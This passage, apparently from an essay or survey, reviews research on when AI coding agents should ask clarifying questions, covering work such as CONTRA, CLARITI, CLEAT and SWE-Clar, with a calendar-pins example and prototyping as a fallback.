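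Agents that decide when to ask often miss necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026). An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs from the same request and asks about where their behaviour differs. For pins, one program might keep a breakfast at 09:00 even when a colleague is dialling in from Berlin, while another might convert the time. Asking about that difference would be useful, but programs also differ in ways that don't matter, and ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions. CONTRA selects questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, and uses each answer to choose the next question or stop. With all four agents tested, it had the highest F1 score, which rewards asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

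*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, because the extra answers brought in irrelevant or unusable information. The paper also describes CLARITI, a model trained to ask questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. CLARITI matched GPT-5, solving 36.8% of tasks, but asked an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

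How often an agent asks questions is also a poor measure of its judgement. An agent that always asked would never miss a vague request, but if half the requests were clear, it would be wrong half the time. *CLEAT* (2026), which covers AI agents in general and not only coding agents, therefore tests its agent on both vague and clear instructions. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones, and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases.

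Most of these experiments replace the user with a program, which makes asking for clarification look easier than it is. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a simulated client has the complete requirements, and a second program checks each reply for accuracy before the coding agent sees it. *ClarEval* (2026) uses scripted answers and tells the agent to ask when an instruction is unclear. This setup can test whether an agent asks good questions, but not whether it would ask without being told.

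A real user may not know the answer. In FeatureLoop, 85 of the 147 later requirements depended on information that the agent didn't have, and in some cases the user would have discovered the need only by trying the software. The user giving the task may also be the wrong person to ask. An office manager who never travels can say what they want from the calendar, but the travellers' old complaints are better evidence of what travellers want. An agent could use those complaints to decide what to ask the manager, such as whether they know that pins would solve most of the problems travellers reported.

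When nobody can answer yet, the agent can build a small version that is easy to remove and let people try it. The team could offer pins to a few hundred travellers and office users before changing the calendar for everyone. It would then learn what they want after using the feature, which it could not learn from the old reports or by asking in advance.
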